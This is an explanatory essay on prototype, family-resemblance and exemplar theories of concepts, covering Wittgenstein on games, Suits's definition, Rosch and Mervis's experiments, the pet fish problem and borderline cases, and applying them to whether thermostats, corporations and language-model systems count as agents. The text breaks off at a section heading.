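# Prototype and Family-Resemblance Accounts of Agency and Goal-Directedness

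## How can a word have a meaning without a definition?

Prototype and family-resemblance accounts are theories of concepts from twentieth-century philosophy and psychology. According to these accounts, a thing can fall under a concept without meeting any fixed set of conditions. Something counts as a game or a chair because it is similar enough to other games or chairs, or because it has enough of their typical features. The theories arose in opposition to a much older view that every word with a clear meaning has a definition, and that understanding the word means grasping that definition.

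The dispute matters most when people disagree about whether a word applies, as they do with "agent". Biologists use it for bacteria, economists for firms, computer scientists for programs, and philosophers often for adult humans and little else. If "agent" has a definition, some of these people are making a mistake, and a better analysis would show who. Otherwise, part of the disagreement may have no answer. The same question arises for "goal-directed", a term for systems that tend to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances.

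### The classical definition

A classical definition is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for falling under a concept. For example, an integer n is odd if and only if n = 2m + 1 for some integer m. A condition is necessary if everything that falls under the concept meets it. Being an integer is necessary for being odd but not enough, since 4 is an integer too. A condition is sufficient if everything that meets it falls under the concept. Being a prime greater than 2 is sufficient for being odd but not necessary, since 9 is odd and not prime. A triangle can likewise be defined as a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Without the word "closed", the definition would also include a zigzag of three straight lines.

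The definition of "odd number" determines whether any whole number is odd, including numbers that nobody has ever written down. It also explains why each odd number counts as odd, and it doesn't allow for degrees, so 7 is no more odd than 4,001. According to the classical theory of concepts, "game" and "agent" also have definitions of this kind, but theirs are harder to state.

### Wittgenstein on games

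The most famous attack on that theory comes from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In sections 65 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a critic who complains that he has talked about all sorts of uses of language without ever saying what is essential to language. Wittgenstein admits this, because he thinks no one thing is common to everything we call language. He uses games to explain how that could be.

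Wittgenstein tells the reader to look at games and check whether they have something in common, rather than assume they must because they share a name. The reader goes from board games to card games to ball games and sees which features they still share. Patience involves no competition, because a person plays it alone. Ball games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it again is not winning anything. Skill at chess is little like skill at tennis, and luck matters in some games and hardly at all in others. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is still amusing, but it lacks most of the other features.

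The search turns up a network of similarities that overlap and criss-cross. Wittgenstein calls them family resemblances, because build, eye colour, gait and temperament recur among relatives without any one trait appearing in all of them. He also compares a concept to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres and not from one fibre that runs the whole length. He rejects the suggestion that all games share the property of being either competitive or skilful or amusing, and so on down the list. He says this is playing with words, like claiming that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

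Wittgenstein then explains why the word "game" is still usable. People explain it by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are games, and they have no more exact explanation themselves. Nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept. Anyone may draw one for a special purpose, as someone might define a pace as 75 centimetres, but people could already measure in paces before that. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area, and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein answers with the example of a man in a city square who points and tells his companion to stand roughly there. The companion knows what to do even though the man has drawn no line.

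The search for a common feature is the weaker half of this argument. It rules out a handof features that an onlooker could notice, but games could still share one that nobody thought to check. The claim that the word works without a boundary does not depend on the search. Even if all games turned out to share something, people would still have learned, used and corrected the word without knowing what it was. Wittgenstein makes this point a few sections later, when he says that if someone drew a sharp boundary, he could accept the resulting concept as akin to his own, but not the boundary as one he had always had in mind.

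### Suits's definition of a game

Bernard Suits, a philosopher of sport, went looking for the feature that nobody had checked. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, claims to give necessary and sufficient conditions for playing a game. There are four elements:

- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball's being in a hole (the "pre-lusory" goal, from the Latin *ludus*, game);
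- means of reaching it that the rules permit;
- rules that forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones;
- a player who accepts those rules just because they make the activity possible.

His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner could reach the finish line sooner by cutting across the infield, but she stays on the track only because the rules require it.

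The last element is the player's attitude. In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas describe a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine. He uses inefficient means, but he is not playing a game, because he would use a machine if he could.

Patience now seems a much less awkward case. The goal is to put the cards in order, and the rules forbid the obvious method of turning the pack face up and sorting it. Patience and tennis have almost no visible features in common, but in both the player pursues a goal and willingly accepts obstacles to reaching it. This shared structure is the basis for Suits's verdict, reported in *Family Games*, that Wittgenstein "saw very little".

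The child with the ball and the children in the ring are harder for Suits's definition to cover. Ring-a-ring-a-roses has no obvious goal that its rules make harder to reach, so a defender of Suits has to say that it is not a game. That reply has some support, because *Spiel*, the word used in the German text, *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, covers much of what English calls "play". Wittgenstein's examples may therefore come from a wider concept than the one Suits defined. *game definition* adds that Suits's formula, read literally, defines playing a game rather than games themselves.

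Other objections challenge the conditions themselves. Jesper Juul, who studies video games, pointed out that one could hold a race in which runners may cut across the infield. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, replies that this is only a shorter race with its own prohibitions, such as those against riding bicycles or setting bear traps for rivals, which seems right. Games of pure chance are a harder case, and Suits grants only that they "almost conform" to his definition. *On the Concept of a Game* (2011) concludes that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position on the definability of 'game'* agrees that Suits found no feature common to all games. It also argues that he had the wrong target, because Wittgenstein opposed only the idea that every definition must state an essence, not definitions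 as such.

If Suits's definition of "game" did succeed, Wittgenstein's main example would be a bad one, and a long record of failed attempts to define another word, such as "agent", would be weaker evidence that no definition exists. But speakers would not necessarily have been using Suits's conditions all along. A classical theorist can say that they knew the conditions tacitly, but that is a claim about psychology, and testing a definition against counterexamples does not establish it.

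Hurka, who wrote the half of the paper that defends Suits, calls the analysis "perfectly persuasive", but thinks a few counterexamples would matter little if it picks out something unified, close to what people mean by "game", and philosophically interesting. He wants it to provide a single explanation of why excellence in games is worth admiring, which is that the rules make the goal hard to reach and doing difficult things is good in itself. If games shared only family resemblances, there would be one explanation for hockey and another for chess. This claim is more modest than a refutation of Wittgenstein, who has little reason to resist it because he allowed people to draw boundaries for special purposes. It also suggests that a better question about "agent" is which boundary would pick out something worth knowing about.

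### Family resemblance, cluster, prototype, exemplar

Writers often use these four terms as if they were interchangeable, though they belong to different kinds of theory.

The instances of a family-resemblance concept are linked by overlapping similarities, though they need not all share any one feature. These similarities don't supply a rule for new cases, and resemblance alone would let in too much, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. Wars involve competition, skill and luck, but nobody calls them games for that reason. *Family resemblances and criteria* raises a related difficulty. Members of an actual family resemble one another because they are related, and a son belongs to the family even if he looks nothing like his father. Readers have taken Wittgenstein to mean instead that games form a family because they resemble one another. If games work the same way as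 actual families, something besides resemblance has to determine which things are games.

A cluster concept does come with a rule: it applies when enough of a list of features are present, with no fixed subset required. Wittgenstein comes close to this idea when he discusses the name "Moses". By "Moses" he means the man who did what the Bible relates of Moses, or a good deal of it, and he has never decided how much. If one description proves false he is ready to lean on another. The simplest way to make "a good deal" exact is to require at least k of n features. Take a toy concept of a game with four features and k = 3:

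| | Set rules | Competition | Skill | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Patience | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Snakes and ladders | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Two friends skimming stones, each trying to outdo the other | no | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the four activities has three features, so all of them count as games. Every column contains a "no", so no feature is common to all four. Chess and snakes and ladders, for example, share rules and competition but differ on the other two features. If membership requires k of n features, any two members share at least 2k − n, which is 2 here. If k is 2, two members may share no features: one could have only rules and competition, and the other only skill and chance. Setting k = n gives the classical definition, and setting k = 1 gives the "either this or that" property that Wittgenstein dismissed as wordplay.

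The rule that a game must have at least k of the four features still gives the concept a sharp boundary. Clock patience, whose outcome depends entirely on how the cards fall, has only two of the features, rules and chance, so with k = 3 it is not a game, though people call it one. One could lower k, add features or give some features more weight, but each change would need its own argument. A classical theorist may object that "has at least three of these four features" is itself a necessary and sufficient condition. That is true, but the dispute was about whether any individual feature is necessary, and under this rule none is.

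Prototype and exemplar theories are psychological proposals about what people have in mind when they sort things. A prototype is a summary of the features typical of a category, weighted by importance, against which people compare new cases. An exemplar is a remembered instance. On the prototype theory, someone who meets an escape room for the first time might match it against a general profile of games in which rules and players count for more than dice. On the exemplar theory, they might recall a treasure hunt at a birthday party and an evening of charades, and notice that the escape room is like those. On both theories, some games will seem better examples than others, an effect that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied experimentally in the 1970s.

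Neither theory rules out a definition. People recognize grandmothers by grey hair and a certain manner, but a grandmother is by definition the mother of a parent. So evidence about how people sort things into a category isn't by itself evidence about what makes something a member of it.

### Six test cases for "agent"

The same questions arise for agency, and they are easier to follow with a fixed set of examples.

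- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough.
- A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims towards sugar by changing direction less often while the concentration is rising.
- A chess program searches through possible sequences of moves and plays the move that it scores highest.
- A corporation owns property, signs contracts and sues people, all through its human officers.
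- A language model without tools has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it can do nothing except return more text.
- A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that its output can edit a file or send a message and the result comes back as new input.

Three short definitions of "agent" all sound reasonable: something that acts on its surroundings, something that pursues goals, and something that acts for reasons. On a first, unrefined reading they sort the cases like this:

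| | Acts on its surroundings | Pursues goals | Acts for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | disputed | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | no |
| Chess program | disputed | yes | disputed |
| Corporation | yes | yes | yes |
| Language model without tools | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Language-model agent | yes | yes | disputed |

Some of these entries are open to challenge. A sceptic about corporations will say that only their officers have reasons. The chess program and the language model without tools are marked "disputed" for acting because they only output symbols, which someone else may or may not act on. Taken literally, "acts on its surroundings" also covers acid that eats through metal. To exclude acid, we have to say what acting involves beyond having effects, and the natural additions are goals and reasons, which are the other two definitions. If we add goals, people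 can dispute whether the thermostat pursues 20 degrees or merely contains a switch. If we add reasons, whether the language models qualify depends on whether the reasons they state help produce what they do. Wittgenstein noticed the same problem with names. If we explain "Moses" as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, someone can raise the same doubts about "Egypt".

One could also treat the three definitions as features of a cluster concept and call something an agent if it meets at least k of them. The corporation meets all three, so it is an agent for any k. The bacterium meets two, so it is an agent unless k is 3. No choice of k settles whether the language model without tools is an agent, because whether it meets each definition is in dispute.

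## How does a prototype account sort cases, and what supports it?

A rule that requires at least k of n features treats all the features as equally important, which is implausible for most everyday concepts. For example, feathers are much better evidence than singing that an animal is a bird. A prototype account allows for this by giving each feature a weight.

### Scoring a case against a prototype

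To apply the account to birds, one lists the features typical of birds and gives each feature i a weight wᵢ. For a new animal x, let mᵢ(x) be 1 if x has feature i and 0 if it doesn't. The animal's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has:

S(x) = w₁m₁(x) + w₂m₂(x) + … + wₙmₙ(x)

The animal counts as a bird if S(x) reaches some threshold t. If every weight is 1 and t = k, this is the k-of-n rule again. For features that come in degrees, such as size, mᵢ can take values between 0 and 1. Here is a small example, with invented weights in brackets:

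| | Feathers (5) | Wings (4) | Flies (3) | Nests in trees (2) | Sings (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 15 |
| Bald eagle | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 14 |
| Penguin | yes | yes | no | no | no | 9 |
| Bat | no | yes | yes | no | no | 7 |

With a threshold of 8, the robin, the eagle and the penguin are birds and the bat is not. The score also ranks the birds by typicality, so the robin is a better example than the penguin. On this account, the same score explains judgments of both membership, which depends on whether the score reaches the threshold, and typicality, which depends on how high the score is.

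The verdicts depend heavily on the weights. If flying had a weight of 5 instead of 3, the bat would tie with the penguin at 9, and no threshold could separate them. A theorist who is free to choose the weights after seeing the verdicts can fit almost any set of verdicts, so the account needs an independent source for the weights.

### Cue validity

One such source is how well a feature predicts the category. Psychologists call this the feature's cue validity, and define it as a conditional probability:

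P(category | feature) = (members of the category with the feature) ÷ (all the things considered that have the feature)

Suppose a wildlife park keeps 50 birds and 150 mammals, and 30 of the mammals are bats. All the birds have feathers and none of the mammals do, so the cue validity of feathers for "bird" is 50/50, or 1. If 45 of the birds can fly, the cue validity of flying is 45/75, or 0.6, because the bats fly too. All 200 animals have a backbone, so the cue validity of a backbone is 50/200, or 0.25. This equals the proportion of birds in the park, so a backbone is no evidence that an animal is a bird.

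These figures depend on what else is in the park. If the owners add 300 butterflies, the cue validity of flying drops to 45/375, or 0.12. The cue validity of a feature for "agent" would also depend on what agents are being compared with, since a feature that distinguishes them from rocks may not distinguish them from thermostats.

A feature's weight should also reflect how common the feature is within the category, because high cue validity alone doesn't make a feature typical. If two of the park's 50 birds are kiwis, being a kiwi has a cue validity of 1 for "bird", but the other 48 birds lack that feature.

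### Rosch and Mervis's experiments

In earlier work, Rosch had asked students to rate on a seven-point scale how well various items fitted their idea of a category such as furniture. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain these typicality ratings. They proposed that an item is typical to the extent that it shares attributes with other members of its category and not with members of other categories.

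Their first experiment used furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing, with 20 items in each category. The furniture ranged from chair, the best example, to telephone, the worst. Four hundred psychology students each saw six items and had 90 seconds to list each one's attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false. If an attribute listed for one item was plainly true of another, the judges credited the second item with it too.

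Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights, as in the scoring formula above.

Students had rated the high-scoring items as typical. The rank correlation between score and typicality (1 means identical orders) was 0.84 for vegetables, 0.85 for fruit, 0.88 for furniture, 0.91 for clothing, 0.92 for vehicles and 0.94 for weapons. Replacing each weight with its logarithm, which reduces the advantage of very common attributes, made little difference.

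Four of the six categories had one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Some of these shared attributes also applied to many things outside the category, as "you eat it" does for fruit. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people who hear about the experiment insist there must be a common feature, even when they can't name one, because they are thinking of the best examples. The same could be true of someone who feels sure that all games have something in common.

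This is good evidence about the features that people notice. The judges could apply an attribute listed for one item to another but could not add new ones, so the count would miss a shared attribute if none of the 400 descriptions in a category mentioned it. Someone would probably mention an attribute like having wheels. But people given 90 seconds to describe tennis are unlikely to write that its rules forbid the more efficient means of reaching a goal, which is the structure Suits found in games.

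Rosch and Mervis also looked at narrower categories, using 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. The correlations between family resemblance and typicality were again high, from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Unlike the items of furniture or clothing, the members of each of these categories had many attributes in common. So typicality can follow family resemblance even when all the members of a category share many attributes.

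They tested the other half of the hypothesis with the pictures of chairs and cars. The more attributes a chair shared with sofas, stools or cushions, the less typical it was (a correlation of −0.67). For cars compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the correlation was −0.86.

Correlations like these don't show that overlapping attributes make an item typical. Perhaps typical items are just more familiar. For this reason Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of their own, made up of strings of letters, so that they could control how much the members overlapped. One category was:

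| String | Family-resemblance score |
|---|---|
| JXPHM | 15 |
| XPHMQ | 19 |
| PHMQB | 21 |
| HMQBL | 21 |
| MQBLF | 19 |
| QBLFS | 15 |

No letter occurs in all six strings. The letter J occurs in one string, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so the score of JXPHM is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Students learned to tell such a category from another that shared no letters with it. They averaged 2.8 errors on the two central strings and 5.5 on the two outer ones. Even after they had learned both categories perfectly, they took 560 milliseconds to classify the central strings and 692 for the outer ones, and they ranked the central strings as better examples. In a control category whose strings all had the same score, none of these differences was significant.

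Another experiment used strings with equal scores but varied how many letters each shared with the rival category. Students made 7.1 errors on the strings that overlapped least and 12.6 on those that overlapped most. The experimenters controlled the overlap, and every string appeared in every run, so familiarity can't explain the results. These are the most convincing experiments in the paper, though letter strings are very different from everyday categories such as fruit.

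Rosch and Mervis claim, more doubtfully, that cue validity is highest for categories at a middle level of generality, such as "chair". They argue that members of "furniture" have too few attributes in common, and that "kitchen chair" shares too many with other kinds of chair. But this can't be right if cue validity is a conditional probability. Every chair is a piece of furniture, so something with legs is at least as likely to be furniture as to be a chair. If "chair" has a special status, explaining it requires a measure that also takes into account how many attributes members share.

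### Effects on speed and order

Typicality also affects how people use ordinary words. They are faster to agree that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and when asked to name birds, they tend to name robins and sparrows early and penguins late. A prototype account can explain both effects. A case with a high score is easier to confirm, and the word "bird" brings to mind the features that robins have and penguins lack.

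Rosch and Mervis respond to the objection that people simply associate the word "robin" more strongly with "bird". They argue that the association itself needs an explanation, and that shared attributes may provide one. They also cite an unpublished study by Mervis, Rosch and Catlin, which found no correlation between how frequent items are and how typical people think they are.

### The exemplar alternative

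None of this shows that people store a summary of the category. A letter string's family-resemblance score also equals the total number of letters it shares with all members of the category, including itself. JXPHM shares 5 letters with itself, then 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 with the other five strings, which again add up to 15. This works in general, because an attribute that belongs to seven members adds 7 to the score whether one counts by attribute or by member. Someone who remembered every string but no summary could therefore rank them by typicality in the same order. Rosch and Mervis say that family resemblance describes the structure of a category, not the process by which people classify things.

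Exemplar theories take the second way of counting literally. In an example from the textbook chapter *5.3 Theories of Concept Representation*, someone who sees an unfamiliar food adds up its similarities to the vegetables they remember, does the same for fruits and meats, and chooses the category with the highest total.

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the best-known version, the context model, in 1978. In their model the similarity between a new case x and a remembered case y is a product. Each feature on which they match contributes a factor of 1, and each feature i on which they differ contributes a factor sᵢ between 0 and 1. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, from the 1980s, extends this to features that vary continuously. In its simplest form it measures the distance between two cases, with a weight wᵢ for the attention that a person pays to feature i, and turns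 the distance into a similarity:

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|

s(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y))

The constant c determines how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The probability that a person puts x in category A rather than B is the share of the total similarity that comes from remembered members of A:

P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) ÷ (Σ s(x, a) + Σ s(x, b))

The sums run over the remembered members a of A and b of B. If the features are all yes-or-no, a mismatch on feature i multiplies the similarity by sᵢ = e^(−c·wᵢ), which gives the Medin and Schaffer model.

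Because the factors multiply, one very close match counts for more than several loose ones. If every sᵢ is 0.2, a remembered case with one mismatch contributes 0.2 and a case with three contributes 0.008. Exemplars also preserve which features occur together. A prototype of "bird" might record that many birds are small and that many sing, but not that the singers are mostly small.

Prototype and exemplar accounts make different predictions about some categories. Suppose an island has two species of bird. In species A, the males are small and sing, and the females are large and silent. In species B, the males are large and sing, and the females are small and silent. If a prototype account gives weight p to being small and q to singing, the males and females of A score p + q and 0, and those of B score q and p. Both pairs add up to p + q, so no threshold can put both sexes of A on one side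 and both sexes of B on the other. An exemplar account can separate the species. If a difference in size multiplies the similarity between two birds by s₁ and a difference in song multiplies it by s₂, both less than 1, then a small singing bird has a total similarity of 1 + s₁s₂ to species A and s₁ + s₂ to species B. The difference is (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), which is always positive.

Psychologists call two categories linearly separable if a weighted sum of their features can separate them. If people classify by adding up features, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, describe four earlier experiments by Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel that found no such advantage. This counts against simple prototype accounts, at least for artificial categories. The two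 theories make very similar predictions for most real categories, which are seldom as awkward as the two species on the island.

### When people make their own categories

If people naturally think in family resemblances, we might expect them to form such categories on their own. Medin and colleagues set out to show that they do. They made ten drawings of cartoon animals that differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Each feature had two values, coded here as 0 and 1, so four digits describe each animal. Five animals were 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, which all differ from 1111 in at most one feature. The other five were 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000, which all differ from 0000 in at most one feature.

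The experimenters asked students to divide the animals into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural. If the features count equally, the family-resemblance sort is better than a sort by a single feature such as number of legs. In the family-resemblance sort, an animal has on average 9.6 matching features with the rest of its own group and 6.4 with the other group, compared with 9.2 and 7.2 in the single-feature sort.

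No student produced the family-resemblance sort, and all of them sorted by a single feature. The experimenters then changed the materials and the instructions in one experiment after another:

| Materials and instructions | Students | Family-resemblance sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with six features | 20 | 1 |
| Instruction to use all the features | 32 | 0 |
| Explanation that the animals form two genetically related groups | 50 | 0 |
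| Features with three values, which don't divide evenly into two groups | 41 | 8 |
| People described by introvert and extrovert traits, in the same few words each time | 12 | 3 |
| The same, with different words for each person | 14 | 10 |
| Animals, with the information that half of them can fly | 24 | 9 |

Even the 8 sorts in the fourth row are mostly accidental. When the students explained their sorts, only one explanation fitted a family-resemblance principle. Fourteen of the 41 still sorted by one feature, for example by looking for tiny differences between the tails of medium length.

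The last three rows look different because the features there are related. A student who notices that the people in one pile would be fun at a party has a reason to put "boisterous" and "talkative" together. Another experiment tested this directly with lists of symptoms. The symptoms within each of two pairs always occurred together, but only one pair, such as dizziness and earache, had an obvious causal connection. Of 38 students, 21 sorted by the connected pair and 7 by the unconnected one.

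Medin and colleagues conclude that the features of a bird are related. Hollow bones, wings and nests in trees all have to do with flying, and this common cause may be what makes "bird" a natural category. Their experiments test how people create categories, though, not how they use a word they already know. The experimenters also showed all the animals at once, which makes it easy to look for a rule, whereas children meet birds one at a time. The paper cites work by Deborah Kemler-Nelson in which adults relied more on overall similarity when the experimenter encouraged them not to be analytic. So the results don't undermine Rosch and Mervis's correlations, but they make it much less likely that people form categories just by adding up matches between unrelated features. They also suggest that a list of features of agency would need an explanation of why those features belong together.

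### Typicality without degrees of membership

In early work, psychologists often treated graded typicality ratings as a sign that a concept has no definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this by repeating Rosch's experiments with concepts that clearly have definitions (odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures) alongside sports, vehicles, fruits and vegetables.

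People gave graded ratings for the well-defined categories as well as the others. They will say that 400 is a better even number than 798, though divisibility by 2 is all that makes a number even. In both kinds of category, they were also quicker to confirm that an item was a member if it was a typical one. In a third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues first asked people whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. People judged that odd number and the other well-defined categories are all-or-none, but still rated some members as better examples than others.

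Graded typicality doesn't show that a concept lacks a definition, because "even number" has one and people still rate some even numbers as better examples than others. It also doesn't show that membership comes in degrees. The people in the third experiment had just denied that it does, so their ratings can't have been reports of degrees of membership. If a survey found that people consider a dog a better example of an agent than a corporation, that would not show that "agent" has no definition, or that a dog is more of an agent.

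Armstrong and colleagues outline a dual theory to explain their results. A concept has a core, which determines what falls under it, and a separate procedure that people use to identify instances quickly. Grey hair, for example, helps people identify grandmothers but isn't part of the concept's core. Typicality ratings and response times may reflect only the procedure. This would reconcile the classical theory with the typicality data, but it isn't evidence that "fruit" or "agent" has a definition at its core, and Armstrong and colleagues don't claim that it is. They also argue that lists of features of any sort are too limited to describe mental categories in general.

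Defenders of prototypes can reasonably reply that although ratings alone prove little, Rosch and Mervis had other evidence. Fruits that share more attributes with other fruits are rated more typical, and hardly any attribute is common to all fruits. Even numbers all share an attribute that everyone can state, and their ratings can be explained in other ways, such as by 400 being a round number. This reply gives typicality a smaller role, since prototype theories predict it and its absence would count against them, but several other theories are also compatible with it.

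Typicality ratings are not enough to show that membership is graded. The psychologist James Hampton defends similarity-based accounts, but Hampton (1998) stresses that rating typicality and deciding whether something belongs are different tasks. Someone can be certain that penguins are birds and still rate them as poor examples. In the scoring formula, many cases lie well above the threshold, where a higher score increases typicality but does not affect membership. People's unstable verdicts about borderline cases, which Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg studied in *Natural categories*, are better evidence for graded membership.

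### The pet fish problem

Another objection concerns how prototypes combine in phrases. If the meanings of "pet" and "fish" are prototypes, there ought to be some way to combine them into the meaning of "pet fish". In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith examined a rule from fuzzy set theory, in which things can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. Under this rule, the degree to which something is both A and B is the smaller of the degree to which it is A and the degree to which it is B.

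A guppy is not a very typical pet or fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose it scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. The rule takes the smaller score, so it gives the guppy only 0.4 as a pet fish. Different scores wouldn't help, because the rule can never score the guppy higher as a pet fish than as a pet or as a fish.

This refutes the rule as an account of typicality, but it is much weaker evidence against the rule as an account of membership. A guppy is fully a pet, fully a fish, and fully a pet fish. Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee defended prototypes in 1995 partly by distinguishing typicality from membership.

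Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore make a more general version of the objection in *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996). People can understand an unlimited number of phrases they have never heard before. The obvious explanation is that they work out a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its parts and how the parts fit together, so concepts must combine in this way. Prototypes don't, because someone could know all about typical pets and typical fish without knowing that typical pet fish are small and colourful and live in bowls. Fodor and Lepore conclude that concepts are not prototypes. Fodor had also argued that many phrases have no prototype at all. For example, everyone understands "non-cat", but it is hard to think what a typical non-cat would be.

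Several psychologists have tried to show how prototypes could combine. *Combining Prototypes* offers a model for adjective-noun phrases. The prototype of "apple" includes attributes such as colour and shape, each with a set of possible values that have more or less support. In "red apple", the adjective shifts all the support for colour to red and makes colour matter more when an object is compared with the prototype. The model is meant only for phrases that have prototypes, and the paper acknowledges that there is more to a concept than its prototype. The model works best when the modifier affects a single attribute, whereas "pet" affects many, including an animal's size, where it lives and who feeds it.

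Hampton's model is more flexible. The phrase inherits features from both of its parts, and features that are important to either part tend to survive. If two features conflict, one drops out, so a pet fish is not warm and cuddly. People then add other features from experience, such as the bowl. Hampton supported this model with studies of how people classify things under phrases. Some participants accepted chess as "a sport that is a game" but not as "a sport". This is a mistake by the ordinary logic of "and", but it makes sense if people compare chess with a blended prototype, where its game features help make up for the sport features it lacks.

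Fodor and Lepore could reply that appealing to experience concedes their main point. If people need to have seen pet fish to know what typical ones are like, they don't derive the phrase's prototype from the prototypes of its parts. That seems correct, and "trout flashlight", an example from *Concepts and Categorization*, strengthens the objection. In a conversation about fishing, it would mean a flashlight for catching trout, but in another setting it could mean one with a picture of a trout on it. The prototypes of "trout" and "flashlight" don't determine which meaning is intended.

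But the objection only succeeds if a concept is nothing more than its prototype. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, distinguish between structure that a concept contains and structure that it is merely linked to. They propose that a concept is an unstructured mental symbol with links to a prototype and to other kinds of information. The symbols for "pet" and "fish" can then combine as words do, while people can get the prototype of a pet fish from any available source. This answers the objection, and the prototype still explains typicality and quick recognition. But if the prototype isn't the concept itself, something else may determine what falls under the concept, as in the dual theory.

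The problem matters for compounds such as "artificial agent", because an artificial X isn't always an X. Artificial light is light, but an artificial flower isn't a flower. A language-model agent might be one of the best examples of an artificial agent and still be a poor example of an agent, just as a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet. Hampton's results suggest that some people could even accept that a system is an artificial agent and deny that it is an agent. Engineers and journalists readily call such systems "AI agents", but this is therefore weak evidence about whether they think of them as agents. A survey would have to ask about the word "agent" on its own to find that out.

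## What makes a case a gray area?

A case is in a gray area when a concept neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. On a prototype account, this can happen in at least four ways. The case's score may be close to the threshold. People may disagree about how much weight each feature should have. The case may have some features but lack others that normally occur with them. Or nobody may have foreseen a case of that kind. Competent speakers hesitate or disagree in all four situations, but learning more about the case helps in only some of them.

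### How often people disagree

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg's classic 1978 study, thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then decided again about a month later. They agreed both times that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them.

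*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that 17% of the answers differed from the majority's and 12% changed between the two sessions. A replication by Hampton, Danièle Dubois and Wenchi Yeh found 19% and 10%. These averages include many easy items. For borderline items, *Nature of Categories* reports that up to 22% of answers changed.

Suppose people had no settled opinions and answered each question at random, with the same odds for everyone. If the probability of the minority answer to a question is q, a person would switch answers with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least q because q can't be more than ½. The students would then have changed at least 17% of their answers. If they all had firm opinions and merely disagreed with each other, they would have changed none. They actually changed 12%, which suggests that people are partly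 unsure about borderline cases and partly hold different but stable views. Hampton (2007) draws the same conclusion in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*.

### Scores near the threshold

Hampton explains such data with a threshold model. As in the scoring formula, typicality and membership both depend on similarity to the prototype, but the threshold for membership varies between people, and between occasions for the same person. The probability that someone says "yes, it belongs" therefore stays near 0 for dissimilar items, rises gradually with similarity through a borderline region, and levels off at 1.

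One version of the curve has a lower limit L, below which nobody says yes, and an upper limit H, above which everybody does. For a score S between them, the degree of membership M is:

M = 2[(S − L) ÷ (H − L)]² in the lower half of the region

M = 1 − 2[(H − S) ÷ (H − L)]² in the upper half

If L is 6 and H is 14, a score of 8 gives 0.125, a score of 10 gives 0.5, and a score of 12 gives 0.875.

Hampton had already tested the model on the 1978 data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), using 482 of the items. One group's typicality ratings predicted about 86% of the variance in how often another group accepted an item as a member of its category. The correlation was still 0.85 for the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted, where a good fit is harder to get. But 36 items fit poorly. People accepted whales as fish less often than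 typicality predicted, and tomatoes as fruit more often. People may give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality, and more to an item's underlying nature when they decide whether it belongs.

Whether more facts would settle a case near the threshold depends on why it is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who looks as if he might be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive, she can try a better test. A case is a relative borderline case if some further test would settle it, and an absolute one if no possible inquiry could. Similarly, if we don't know whether an animal has feathers, we can look. But if we know all its features and its score is still within the range where thresholds vary, nothing more we could learn about the animal would settle the case.

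People seem to be aware of this. In a study that Hampton reports, people who had called a case "intermediate" then chose a reason for their answer. They chose ignorance about a third of the time, mostly for biological categories. Otherwise, they said that the terms were ambiguous or that the question didn't specify a broad or narrow sense.

### Disagreement over the weights

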